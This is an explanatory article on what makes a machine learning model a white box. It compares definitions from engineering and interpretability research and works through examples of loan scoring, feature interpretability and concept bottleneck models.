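# What makes a machine learning model a white box: the requirements, and how they change the way models are built

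## What do "white box" and "black box" mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, a white-box model is one whose workings people can understand from the model itself. A black-box model turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Lenders, hospitals and courts use both kinds. The labels come from engineering, where they had somewhat different meanings, and researchers still disagree about which models deserve which label.

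### The parts of a model

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given certain parameters. Suppose a lender wants to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay a loan. The input variables, such as the number of late payments on the applicant's record, are the features. The parameters are the numbers inside the function that say how much each feature counts. Here is a small model of this kind, with invented numbers:

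log-odds of default = −2.8 + 0.8 × (late payments) + 1.2 × (debt ratio over 40%) − 0.4 × (over five years at the address)

Late payments are a count. The other two features are yes-or-no questions, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debts. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back into a probability.

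Take an applicant with two late payments, a high debt ratio and a recent move:

−2.8 + (0.8 × 2) + (1.2 × 1) − (0.4 × 0) = 0

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50% risk of default. If the same person had lived at the address for six years, the log-odds would be −0.4 and the risk about 40%. If they had a third late payment instead, the log-odds would be 0.8 and the risk about 69%. Each late payment multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever the answers to the other questions.

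The four numbers in the formula come from data. Before training, someone chooses the general form, here a weighted sum of three features plus a constant. All the functions that can be made by filling in the four numbers form the model class, which in this case is called logistic regression. Training then picks one member of the class. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) gives the neural network as a typical example of a model class. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. The developer fixes the layout of the layers, and training sets the weights on the connections, which may number in the billions.

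To pick a member of the class, training needs a measure of how wrong a model is, called the loss. Logistic regression normally uses the logistic loss, which for each past borrower is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A borrower with no late payments, low debts and a recent move has log-odds of −2.8, a risk of about 6%. If that borrower repays, the loss is 0.06. If the borrower defaults, it is 2.86, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the past borrowers.

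Those past borrowers are the training data. A flexible enough model can fit them almost perfectly by learning patterns that occur in their data by chance, and it will then do badly on new applicants, so developers measure performance on separate test data. Winter and colleagues want the developer not to see the test data while building the model, and they note that inexperienced developers easily make the mistake of reporting training performance instead of test performance. Test performance is a reliable guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same process as past ones. A lender who trained and tested a model on borrowers from an economic boom would have little assurance that it would work in a recession.

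### Where the boxes come from

Engineers used the term "black box" well before machine learning adopted it, and it spread from radar research during the Second World War. The preface to the 1961 second edition of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gives an early definition of both "black box" and "white box". Wiener, a mathematician, was thinking of electrical circuits. A black box is a device that performs a definite operation on its input, but whose structure the engineer does not necessarily know. A white box is a similar circuit that the engineer has built to a definite plan to produce an input-output relation chosen in advance. Wiener described the terms as "of not very well determined usage", and their usage is still fairly unsettled.

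Wiener wanted white boxes in order to imitate black boxes. To do this, one feeds the same random electrical noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output, and averages the product over time. That average is the white box's weight. The weighted sum of the white boxes' outputs then behaves like the black box, even though, as Wiener noted, their internal structures may be "vastly different".

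The metaphor became a scale in system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of changing systems from measured inputs and outputs. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, rank models by how much prior physical knowledge goes into them, from "snow-white" to "pit-black". An engineer writes the equations of a snow-white model from first principles and learns nothing from data. Usually, though, some physical constant has no known value. If the engineer cannot measure it separately and has to estimate it from the system's recorded behaviour, the model is off-white, or grey-box.

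Darker grey models use less physics. Ljung, in *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, describes a "semi-physical" grade with the half-joking rule that it should require only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. For a black-box model, the engineer fits a flexible general-purpose function, such as a small neural network, without considering what happens inside the system. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) gives similar definitions and adds that white and grey models have the advantage that their parameters can have a physical meaning, which lets an engineer compare them with other sources. But these models take more work to build, and Schoukens and Ljung report that industry much prefers physical models but often cannot afford them.

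By this standard, the loan model is at or near the black end, because someone fitted a convenient general formula to records instead of deriving one from a theory of borrowing. Yet anyone with a pocket calculator can follow it. A first-principles simulation may consist of thousands of differential equations, and it is still white however hard it is to follow. So the same model can be black in the engineers' sense and white in the sense used in the opening paragraph, or the reverse.

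### Access, understanding and theory

Much of the confusion about the term "white box" goes away once readers ask what a writer means by it. The writer may mean that we have access to the model's internals, that we understand them, or that we have a theory from which the mechanism follows.

Winter and colleagues use "white box" to mean a model whose inner workings can be accessed. Their paper, by the testing company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, is about certifying machine learning products. They hold that neural networks are white boxes because a developer can trace every operation down to the single bit and repeat it with the same result. With a real black box, an auditor could only feed in inputs and record outputs, and would have to try every possible input to be sure of its behaviour. This is a sensible definition for an auditor. But Winter and colleagues grant that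 a neural network carries out so many operations that people can hardly, if at all, grasp how they work together, and they deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition. They also accept that the same models are black boxes to the users of a service, who normally cannot look inside.

To understand a model, a person needs not only access to it but also the ability to follow how its inputs lead to its output. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes two reasons this may not be possible. The model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or it may be proprietary. Some models are both. Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but public model uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to submit test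 cases to a proprietary one.

Rudin gives COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, as an example of a model that is probably proprietary but not complicated. (The same paper faults COMPAS for needing more than 130 factors, so "not complicated" presumably refers to the formula rather than the data it requires.) An owner who wants to keep a model secret also has a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one. The loan model would be a proprietary black box if the lender refused to publish its four numbers, and publishing them would fully solve the problem. Gambhir and colleagues also count common large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, as proprietary black boxes because users have no access to them. If a company released all the weights, users would have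 access to the model but still wouldn't understand it, because the weights are billions of numbers they couldn't interpret.

Some machine learning researchers also use "white box" in the engineers' sense, for a model whose mechanism follows from theory. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) presents CRATE, a version of the transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Its designers started with a mathematical objective that rewards compact and sparse representations of the data, and derived each layer as a step towards that objective. They call CRATE a white box because its objective, its operations and the representations it learns are all "fully interpretable mathematically". A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), keeps the label and reports measurements in which each layer reduces the two quantities it was designed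 to reduce.

This explains why the layers have the form they have, and most networks come with no comparable explanation. But the numbers in each layer still come from training, and someone who wanted to know why CRATE gave a particular picture a particular label would have to work through all of them.

The loan model has the opposite gap. A clerk can see that five years at an address lowers the log-odds of default by 0.4 without knowing why long-term residents default less, or whether they would still do so if the lender paid them to stay. Rudin distinguishes how a model works from how the world works, and notes that the weights in a purely predictive model do not reflect causes. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for the ability to understand a model's inner workings, and "explainability" for the ability to connect those workings with knowledge of the subject. Many other writers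 use "explainability" for methods that describe a black box from outside.

### Which types of model qualify?

Some types of model, such as nearest neighbour, can also be hard to classify as white box or black box. To score a loan applicant, a nearest-neighbour model finds, say, the ten most similar past borrowers and reports what share of them defaulted. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, lists nearest neighbour as interpretable, along with linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learning and the naive Bayes classifier.

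Nearest neighbour is arguably either a white box or a black box. The lender can show an applicant the ten most similar earlier borrowers, seven of whom defaulted, and most people would accept that as an intelligible reason. But the model has no formula to read, only the whole file of past borrowers and a rule for measuring similarity, and nobody can tell from these how a third late payment generally affects the prediction. People have a fair idea of what a similar borrower is when there are three features, but probably not when there are three hundred.

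Writers disagree about random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The German catalogue's list includes decision trees but not random forests. Winter and colleagues attribute the popularity of random forests to their "simple interpretations", while Rudin groups random forests with deep neural networks as complex classifiers.

The label affects what a developer has to document. Under the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, a developer who uses no interpretable model has to document why. The requirements for explaining results also differ. For a decision tree, the developer shows which branches led to the decision, and for a linear model, which features weighed most. For a black box, the developer has to describe the additional methods that produce the explanations. A lender using a random forest would therefore have to document different things depending on whether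 the assessor considered the forest interpretable.

A list of model types can't reliably separate white boxes from black boxes, because models of the same type vary so much in size. People can read a decision tree with eight leaves but not one with eight thousand, and the same is true of a logistic regression with three features or three thousand. Rudin regards interpretability as a spectrum and thinks each field of application has to define it for itself.

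From here on, "white box" means that a stated group of people can understand from the model itself how it gets from input to output. The group must be named because a statistician can easily read log-odds, but a loan applicant may not be able to. Access to the model is necessary but not enough, so a neural network with public weights is still a black box if nobody can follow how it works. A theory of the mechanism may help people understand a model, but they can understand the loan formula without one.

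Developers who use a black box often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. If the lender used a large neural network instead of the formula, an analyst could train a small decision tree to imitate the network's outputs, and report that the network tends to turn down people with recent late payments. Other methods divide a single prediction among the features, or look for a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller debt. The imitating tree resembles Wiener's bank of white boxes. It can match the network's outputs while working differently inside, so its account of the reasons may be wrong. The loan formula needs no separate explanation because its reasons are the terms it adds up. For the applicant at 50%, it adds 1.6 for late payments and 1.2 for debt to the starting value of −2.8.

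## Which requirements have been proposed, and what do they share?

Researchers have proposed requirements for understandable models since at least the 1980s. Their lists overlap, but they wrote them for different reasons, which explain much of the content.

### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, published three criteria for machine learning in 1988. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that he judged learning programs separately on how accurately they predict and how well people can comprehend what they have learned. A program meets his weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to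 a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) quotes a chess story that shows Michie's reasons. A computer scientist named Thompson loaded the moves of an endgame, king and queen against king and rook, into a gigantic look-up table. He invited International Masters to show how to win with the queen against the machine. It defended in ways they found bizarre, such as moving the king and rook apart, and the masters ended up "grasping air". Michie thought that machine-learning programs that cannot explain their decisions put people in much the same position. Access to the table would not have helped the masters much, because it contained only moves, without reasons for them.

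Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. Muggleton and colleagues think this is partly because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so later definitions of machine learning kept only accuracy. To measure comprehensibility, they adapted the reading tests that schoolchildren take. Participants briefly study a learned program, then answer questions about new cases without looking at it. Muggleton and colleagues define the program's comprehensibility as the participants' average accuracy. In one experiment, participants could not learn a concept from examples alone, but they could correctly apply the definition that a learning system called Metagol produced.

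Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the benefit to the learner as a subtraction:

effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples

The scores come from two randomly chosen groups of similar people. Suppose loan clerks who studied past borrowers judge 60% of new cases correctly, and clerks who studied the loan formula instead judge 70% correctly. The effect is then 10 percentage points. A learner is ultra-strong only if the effect is above zero and too large to be explained by chance.

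The effect can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) reports experiments with simple two-person games in which a machine-learned theory helped people only if it stayed within a "cognitive window", roughly a limit on how demanding it is to use. People given a theory outside the window did significantly worse than people who learned unaided. In the 2025 study, explanations written by language models gave learners no advantage over studying alone, although other language models had rated them above hand-written templates. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may teach better, but the result is a good reason to test explanations on people instead of relying on another model's ratings.

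*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that the ultra-strong criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question". The strong criterion is much looser. A formula with 2,000 terms meets it because the formula is a symbolic expression, whether or not anyone can use it.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

By 2016 many papers were calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that such claims could have a "quasi-scientific character". He suggested that people ask for interpretability when the quantity that training optimizes leaves out something they care about. For example, an employer can train a hiring model to predict productivity, but it is hard to write ethics and legality into the loss.

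Lipton separated three things that people might mean by a transparent model:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for a prediction.
- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For some procedures, for example, we can prove that they will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet.

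The loan model with three features passes at all three levels. A clerk with a calculator can score an applicant in a minute or two. Each feature has a plain meaning, and each weight describes how strongly that feature goes with default. As for training, the average logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so any sound method ends up at the same four numbers. (There are exceptions, for instance if some combination of the features perfectly separates the defaulters from everyone else.)

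Suppose the lender keeps the same kind of formula but uses 2,000 features, all with plain descriptions. At ten seconds per feature, the clerk would need about five and a half hours to score one applicant, so the model is no longer practically simulatable. It is still largely decomposable, since the clerk can look up any feature and read its weight. Training is also still well understood. If two features duplicate each other, many sets of weights fit equally well, but with a small penalty on large weights, only one set is best.

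A model can also be easy to calculate by hand without being decomposable. If the lender bought three anonymous scores from a data broker and put them into the formula, the clerk could do the arithmetic as quickly as before without knowing what the scores measured. Lipton says that anonymous or highly engineered features can prevent a model from being decomposable.

He also warns against trusting decomposability too much, because the weight on a feature depends on which other features the model includes. For example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. With 2,000 features, the clerk's reading of any single weight depends on many conditions that the clerk can't check.

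This is close to how real lenders work. Lipton cites a technical report by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The models' features include the number of late payments and the debt ratio. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large enough ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that human decision-makers have none of the three forms of transparency, though they can often give reasons for what they did.

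### Longer lists, and the audience

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) wrote *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* to organize a scattered literature in which different research communities meant different things by "explanation". European data protection law was also about to give people some right to an explanation. Credit scoring was one of their examples of why explanations matter. They cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three big American credit bureaus, and nobody outside the bureaus could tell why.

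The requirements proposed in earlier papers include interpretability, accuracy, fidelity, fairness, privacy, usability, reliability, robustness, causality, scalability, generality and monotonicity. Fidelity is how closely a model imitates a black box. A model is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature can only push the prediction in one direction. The loan model is monotonic in late payments because one more late payment always raises the predicted risk.

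This list is circular as a definition of a white box because it includes interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues describe interpretability as the extent to which people can understand the model or its predictions, and note that researchers often use the model's size as a proxy for it. Most of the other items are desirable in any model, and a black box can also be fair, private and scalable. Fidelity matters when one model imitates another, so it doesn't apply to a lender who uses the loan formula directly. The items can also conflict. A lender who uses a nearest-neighbour model and shows an applicant the ten most similar borrowers explains the decision but fails to protect those borrowers' privacy.

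Their three "dimensions" of interpretability are more useful here. The first is scope, which is whether a person can understand the whole logic of a model (global interpretability) or only the reasons for a single decision (local interpretability). The second is how much time the user has. A loan officer can study a longer explanation than someone responding to an imminent disaster. The third is the user's expertise, since experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model. Guidotti and colleagues found that few of the works they reviewed considered expertise and none ran real experiments on how long an explanation takes to understand.

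Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, had a more practical worry. Researchers were applying the word "interpretation" to pictures, sentences and equations alike, and practitioners had no way to choose among the methods. They proposed three criteria:

- **Predictive accuracy** is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. A good average is not enough if the model does badly on one group, or changes a lot when someone trains it on slightly less data.
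- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned.
- **Relevancy** depends on the audience. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they have chosen. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, though the interpretations should be consistent.

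The first two criteria distinguish a bad model from a bad explanation of a model, which are easy to confuse. If late payments did not predict default, the loan formula would still be an exact description of a bad model. A lender that used an accurate neural network with a poor post-hoc explanation would get good predictions but wrong reasons for them.

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) keep the three criteria but make them the first of five tiers of evidence. (Yu also co-wrote the 2019 paper.) The later tiers include review by independent experts, stability, tests on dozens of varied tasks, and new experiments that confirm what the interpretation suggested. Sanchez and Yu also tie relevance more closely to the system's purpose. They consider an explanation irrelevant for that purpose if it gives the people affected by a decision no way to challenge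 it, even if it describes the decision accurately.

The criteria in both papers apply to interpretations, though, rather than to models themselves. Sanchez and Yu's main successful example is a variant of the random forest that picks out stable combinations of features for biologists to examine. Many people would call the forest itself a black box. So a method can score well on these criteria even if its underlying model is not a white box, and post-hoc explanations can have relevancy in particular.

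### The practitioners' two-part formula

Articles for business readers often use a shorter definition. The earliest traceable version is in an interview on the technology news site Silicon Republic with Ryohei Fujimaki, founder of the data-science software company dotData. He gave two requirements for a white-box model: people must be able to understand its features, and "the ML process has to be transparent". dotData's news page appears to list the interview under March 3, 2019. Experfy's *Introduction to the White-Box AI* (2020) repeats the definition word for word without citing a source.

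Fujimaki may not have been the first to state the requirements this way. The label is older. Fast Forward Labs' *Interpretability*, a report for practitioners, had already used "white-box algorithms" for systems designed to be perfectly interpretable. The part about features is also close to what Lipton had written three years earlier.

Fujimaki wanted business users to be able to act on predictions and defend them to auditors. A month earlier, in BigDATAwire's *Making ML Explainable Again* (2019), he had complained about features such as the logarithm of a person's age times the square root of family income per family member. Such features might correlate well with the outcome, he said, but meant nothing to the business. His definition puts features first, which suits the software his company sells, because it generates features automatically and describes them in plain English. This commercial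 interest doesn't make the definition wrong, and most of the academic lists cover features less than he does.

The second half is ambiguous. Fujimaki explains "the ML process" by the form of the finished model, although the phrase sounds like training. People can follow how a linear model multiplies weights by feature values, but not how a neural network transforms its inputs. When he restated the point in eWEEK's *Why White-Box Models in Enterprise Data Science Work More Efficiently* (2020), he again discussed how models generate predictions. Other practitioners do mean training. Packt's textbook chapter *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability* reserves "explainability" for a stricter standard, in which people must understand the training process as well as the predictions. A lender could therefore meet the two-part formula under one reading but not the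 other.

### Does it help to name the user?

Lipton's main warning was that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. Two papers could both call their loan models interpretable even though the models share almost nothing that would justify the label, for example if one has 2,000 clearly described features and the other has three anonymous scores.

The usual reply is that requirements depend on the user and the purpose. Rudin leaves the definition to each field and gives the example of sparsity (using few features or terms), which helps in some fields but not in others. The safety assurance guidance in the University of York's *interpretability techniques* starts with who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, and when. At the lender, an applicant mostly needs to know what to change before applying again. A regulator checking for discrimination needs to see every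 feature and its effect across all applicants.

I think this reply is right but incomplete.

Naming the user settles how much a person has to be able to follow, but not whether they should follow the inputs, the arithmetic or the training. It can also be abused, because a developer who chooses the user after building the model can nearly always find someone who understands it, such as the statistician who helped build it. The developer therefore has to choose the user and the purpose before building the model, and can then use a test like Michie's to check whether those users understand it.

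### Four shared questions

Leaving aside what the lists demand of any good model, most of what remains comes down to four questions:

1. **Do the inputs mean something?** This is half of the practitioners' formula and part of Lipton's decomposability.
2. **Is the form restricted?** Michie's strong criterion demands symbolic form, and Fujimaki favours weighted sums and trees. Murdoch and colleagues describe how developers limit the form of a model in advance, for example by allowing only a few non-zero weights.
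3. **Can a person follow the whole?** Lipton's simulatability and the global interpretability of Guidotti and colleagues both concern this. Michie's ultra-strong criterion comes at it from the other side, by checking what people can do after they have studied the result.
4. **Is the training understood?** Lipton and the Packt textbook include this. The other lists mostly leave it out, so it has the weakest claim to be a shared requirement.

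A model can meet one requirement and fail another, as the 2,000-feature formula does. More recent proposals include a mathematical treatment from 2026. Researchers also use lists like these to classify one another's work.

Predictive accuracy is not among the four, although Michie, Guidotti and Murdoch all include it. Anyone could completely understand a model that assigns every loan applicant a 10% risk of default, but the model wouldn't help a lender decide whom to lend to.

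## Must the input features themselves be understandable?

The input features must be understandable, at least to the people who need to follow the model. A clerk given three anonymous scores could do the model's arithmetic without knowing what the scores measured. Images raise the same problem because their raw inputs are pixels.

### Pixels and named shapes

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, so a model that uses the raw pixels has 784 input features. A decision tree of depth three classifies a picture with at most three yes-or-no tests. One such tree, which split on raw pixel values, got 50% of the digits right on both training and test data. Anyone can carry out its tests by hand, but each one only checks whether a certain pixel is brighter than a certain value, and it isn't at all clear why training selected those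 pixels.

Another tree of the same depth used five named features: the picture's average brightness, the average brightness of its outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. Its questions make sense. If the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, the tree classifies it as a 1, and further down it uses the number of corners to separate 4s from 7s. This tree got only 33% right, even on its training data. At depth ten, where a tree can have up to 1,024 leaves, accuracy rose to about 50%, roughly what the pixel tree achieved with eight leaves.

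The comparison is rough. A tree with eight leaves can predict at most eight of the ten digits, so neither small tree could have scored much above 80%. A better set of named features would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, the comparison fairly illustrates the choice developers often face with images, between inputs that predict well and inputs that people can understand.

### What makes a feature understandable?

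Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that "models are only as interpretable as their features." They spent a year working with child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 from a linear regression with over 400 features. People had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary language, but the features still caused most of the screeners' confusion and distrust. The model and the type of explanation caused much less. One feature appeared as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score when both parents' birth dates were missing, and one expert couldn't imagine how that could be protective.

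Plain wording is therefore only part of what users need. Zytek and colleagues call a feature readable if it uses vocabulary the user knows, unlike a name such as "x12". It is human-worded if it is phrased as the user would put it. A feature is understandable if it refers to something in the real world that the user can reason about. Age usually qualifies, but the logarithm of humidity may not. A feature is meaningful if the user has reason to connect it with the outcome. The missing birth dates were understandable but not meaningful.

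Users may also want to trace a value back to the raw records or recompute it. A student's "test grade over time" comes from test grades, but users can't recompute it from that description because it could be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. They also can't recompute the loan model's "number of late payments" until the lender states how many days late a payment must be to count and how far back the count goes.

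Researchers have paid little attention to what makes a feature interpretable. Zytek and colleagues found that of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 gave any definition and only one measured interpretability with users.

Standard preprocessing often makes good features worse. Three common steps do different amounts of damage:

- **Standardising** subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose borrowers have one late payment on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone with four late payments then gets the value 2, and the loan model's weight of 0.8 per payment becomes 1.2 per standard deviation. The predictions stay the same, but a clerk can't count standard deviations on a credit record. The developer can fix this by converting the values and weights back before showing them to anyone.
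- **Principal component analysis** replaces the features with a few weighted sums of all of them, chosen to preserve as much of the variation in the data as possible. A sum of late payments, debt and years at an address has no everyday name. In a linear model the developer can multiply the weights back out, but then every original feature gets a weight, and the model is no longer short. A tree that splits on components has no such simple translation.
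- **Hashing** uses a scrambling function to assign a huge number of possible inputs, such as employers' names, to a fixed number of columns. Unrelated employers can land in the same column and share a weight. No later arithmetic can separate them, because the model never distinguished them.

### Why good names are not enough

Even a feature that everyone understands can have a weight that misleads them. Some invented numbers show how this can happen in the flu example from Lipton. Take 100 old people, 80 of them vaccinated, and 100 young people, 20 of them vaccinated:

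| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Young | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 6 (7.5%) |
| All | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 12 (12%) |

Vaccinated people have less flu within each age group but more flu overall, because most of them are old. A model that predicts flu from vaccination alone will give vaccination a positive weight. Once the developer adds age, the weight turns negative. Both models describe their data correctly, and "vaccinated" means the same thing in each.

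Correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan from the number of late payments recorded by two credit bureaus, A and B, which nearly always agree:

| Borrower | Late payments, bureau A | Late payments, bureau B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $200 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | $400 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | $500 |

Linear regression fits these borrowers exactly with loss = 100A + 100B. If the fourth borrower's loss were $700 instead, the exact fit would be loss = 300A − 100B, and late payments at bureau B would seem to reduce the loss. The two formulas still give identical predictions for anyone on whom the bureaus agree, because those predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. How that sum is split depends on the fourth borrower, the only one on whom the bureaus disagree.

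When two features have correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Here r is about 0.94, so the variance is about nine times as large and the margin of error about three times as large.

This undermines the usual reading of a weight as the effect of one feature with the others held constant. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, call that reading unrealistic when features change together, as they usually do in medicine. Dropping one feature would help, but medical researchers often want to keep them all because each has its own clinical meaning. Another remedy is commonality analysis, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) describe in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It divides the variation a model explains into the part due to each feature alone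 and the part features share. The lender could instead add the two counts, since the weight on the total is stable.

A client whose mortgage application failed can read off from a linear regression how much each term added to the score. Salih and Wang say that the model can't show the client why the application failed, and they go too far in concluding that linear regressions need explaining as much as complex models do. Correlation between features doesn't obscure the arithmetic. People can follow exactly how 300A − 100B produces a prediction, and they go wrong only if they take the −100 as a fact about borrowers.

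### Concept bottlenecks

Nobody can make a pixel meaningful by renaming it. A developer can, however, train a network to compute concepts, which are properties that people recognise and can name, and let the prediction depend only on those. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays:

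1. A large network turns the pixels into ten concept values, such as how narrow the joint space is and how severe the bone spurs are.
2. A small network turns those ten values, and nothing else, into a severity grade.
3. A radiologist can check the concept values. If a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, the radiologist corrects that value and the small network recomputes the grade.

Training needs X-rays for which experts have recorded both the grade and all ten concepts. It uses a concept loss, which measures how far the computed concepts are from the experts' values, and a task loss, which measures how far the predicted grade is from the true one.

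In independent training, the developer trains the large network on the concept loss alone, and separately trains the small network to predict grades from the experts' own concept values. In joint training, the developer trains both together to minimize

task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Joint training lets the network adjust its concept values in whatever way improves the grade. There is also a sequential version, which trains the concept network first and then trains the small network on its outputs.

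On the X-rays, which were graded from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.42 for the joint model and 0.44 for both the independent model and an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint model got 20% wrong, the independent model 24% and the ordinary network about 17%. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated by copying the experts' labels, so they don't account for a radiologist's mistakes. Independent models gained the most from correction because their small network had learned from true concept values. When Koh and colleagues set λ too low on the X-rays, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse.

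Concept labels are the main practical obstacle. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out that ten concepts mean ten times the annotation cost. Of the 123 papers they surveyed, 72 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels contain errors and gaps.

Many newer systems don't use human labels. A language model lists concepts for each category, and a vision-language model supplies their values by scoring how well a picture matches each concept. Accuracy has improved a lot. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.1% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, compared with 96.6% for a simple classifier that works directly on the same image encoder's output.

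The same design works for text, where a concept might be whether a restaurant review praises the food. Skirzyński and colleagues also count "typed decision models" as concept bottlenecks. In these, a language model answers a developer's fixed questions about a document, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

### Leakage

A bottleneck makes a model understandable only if each concept value carries the information its name suggests and no more. Most of these models use probabilities or scores instead of plain yes-or-no values, which leaves room for extra information, called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

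leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), y is the label, c is the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ is the scores. Leakage is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues used MNIST digits to show that concept probabilities can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a network with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so a second network that used only the two probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary between 4s and everything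 else, so it contains some information about the picture's general shape. Joint training can't have been the cause, because the concept network had never seen the odd-or-even task.

Joint training makes leakage worse, though. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade X-rays using a single concept each. Models given the true value of the concept had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. They could only have done better by passing other information about the grade through the concept value. Independently trained models had errors close to those of the models given true values.

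Some newer bottlenecks barely depend on their concepts. Tapli and colleagues replaced relevant concepts with random strings of letters, and then with vocabulary from an article on Roman law, and the models still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. If one matrix W₁ turns the image encoder's output x into concept values and another, W₂, turns those into a prediction, the result is W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x, which is a single linear classifier on x. With enough concepts, it can be nearly any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. With a non-linear step in the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lower accuracy by about 25 points. But similar models score about 82% with relevant concepts, so even this version probably classifies more than half the images correctly using meaningless concepts, compared with 1% by guessing.

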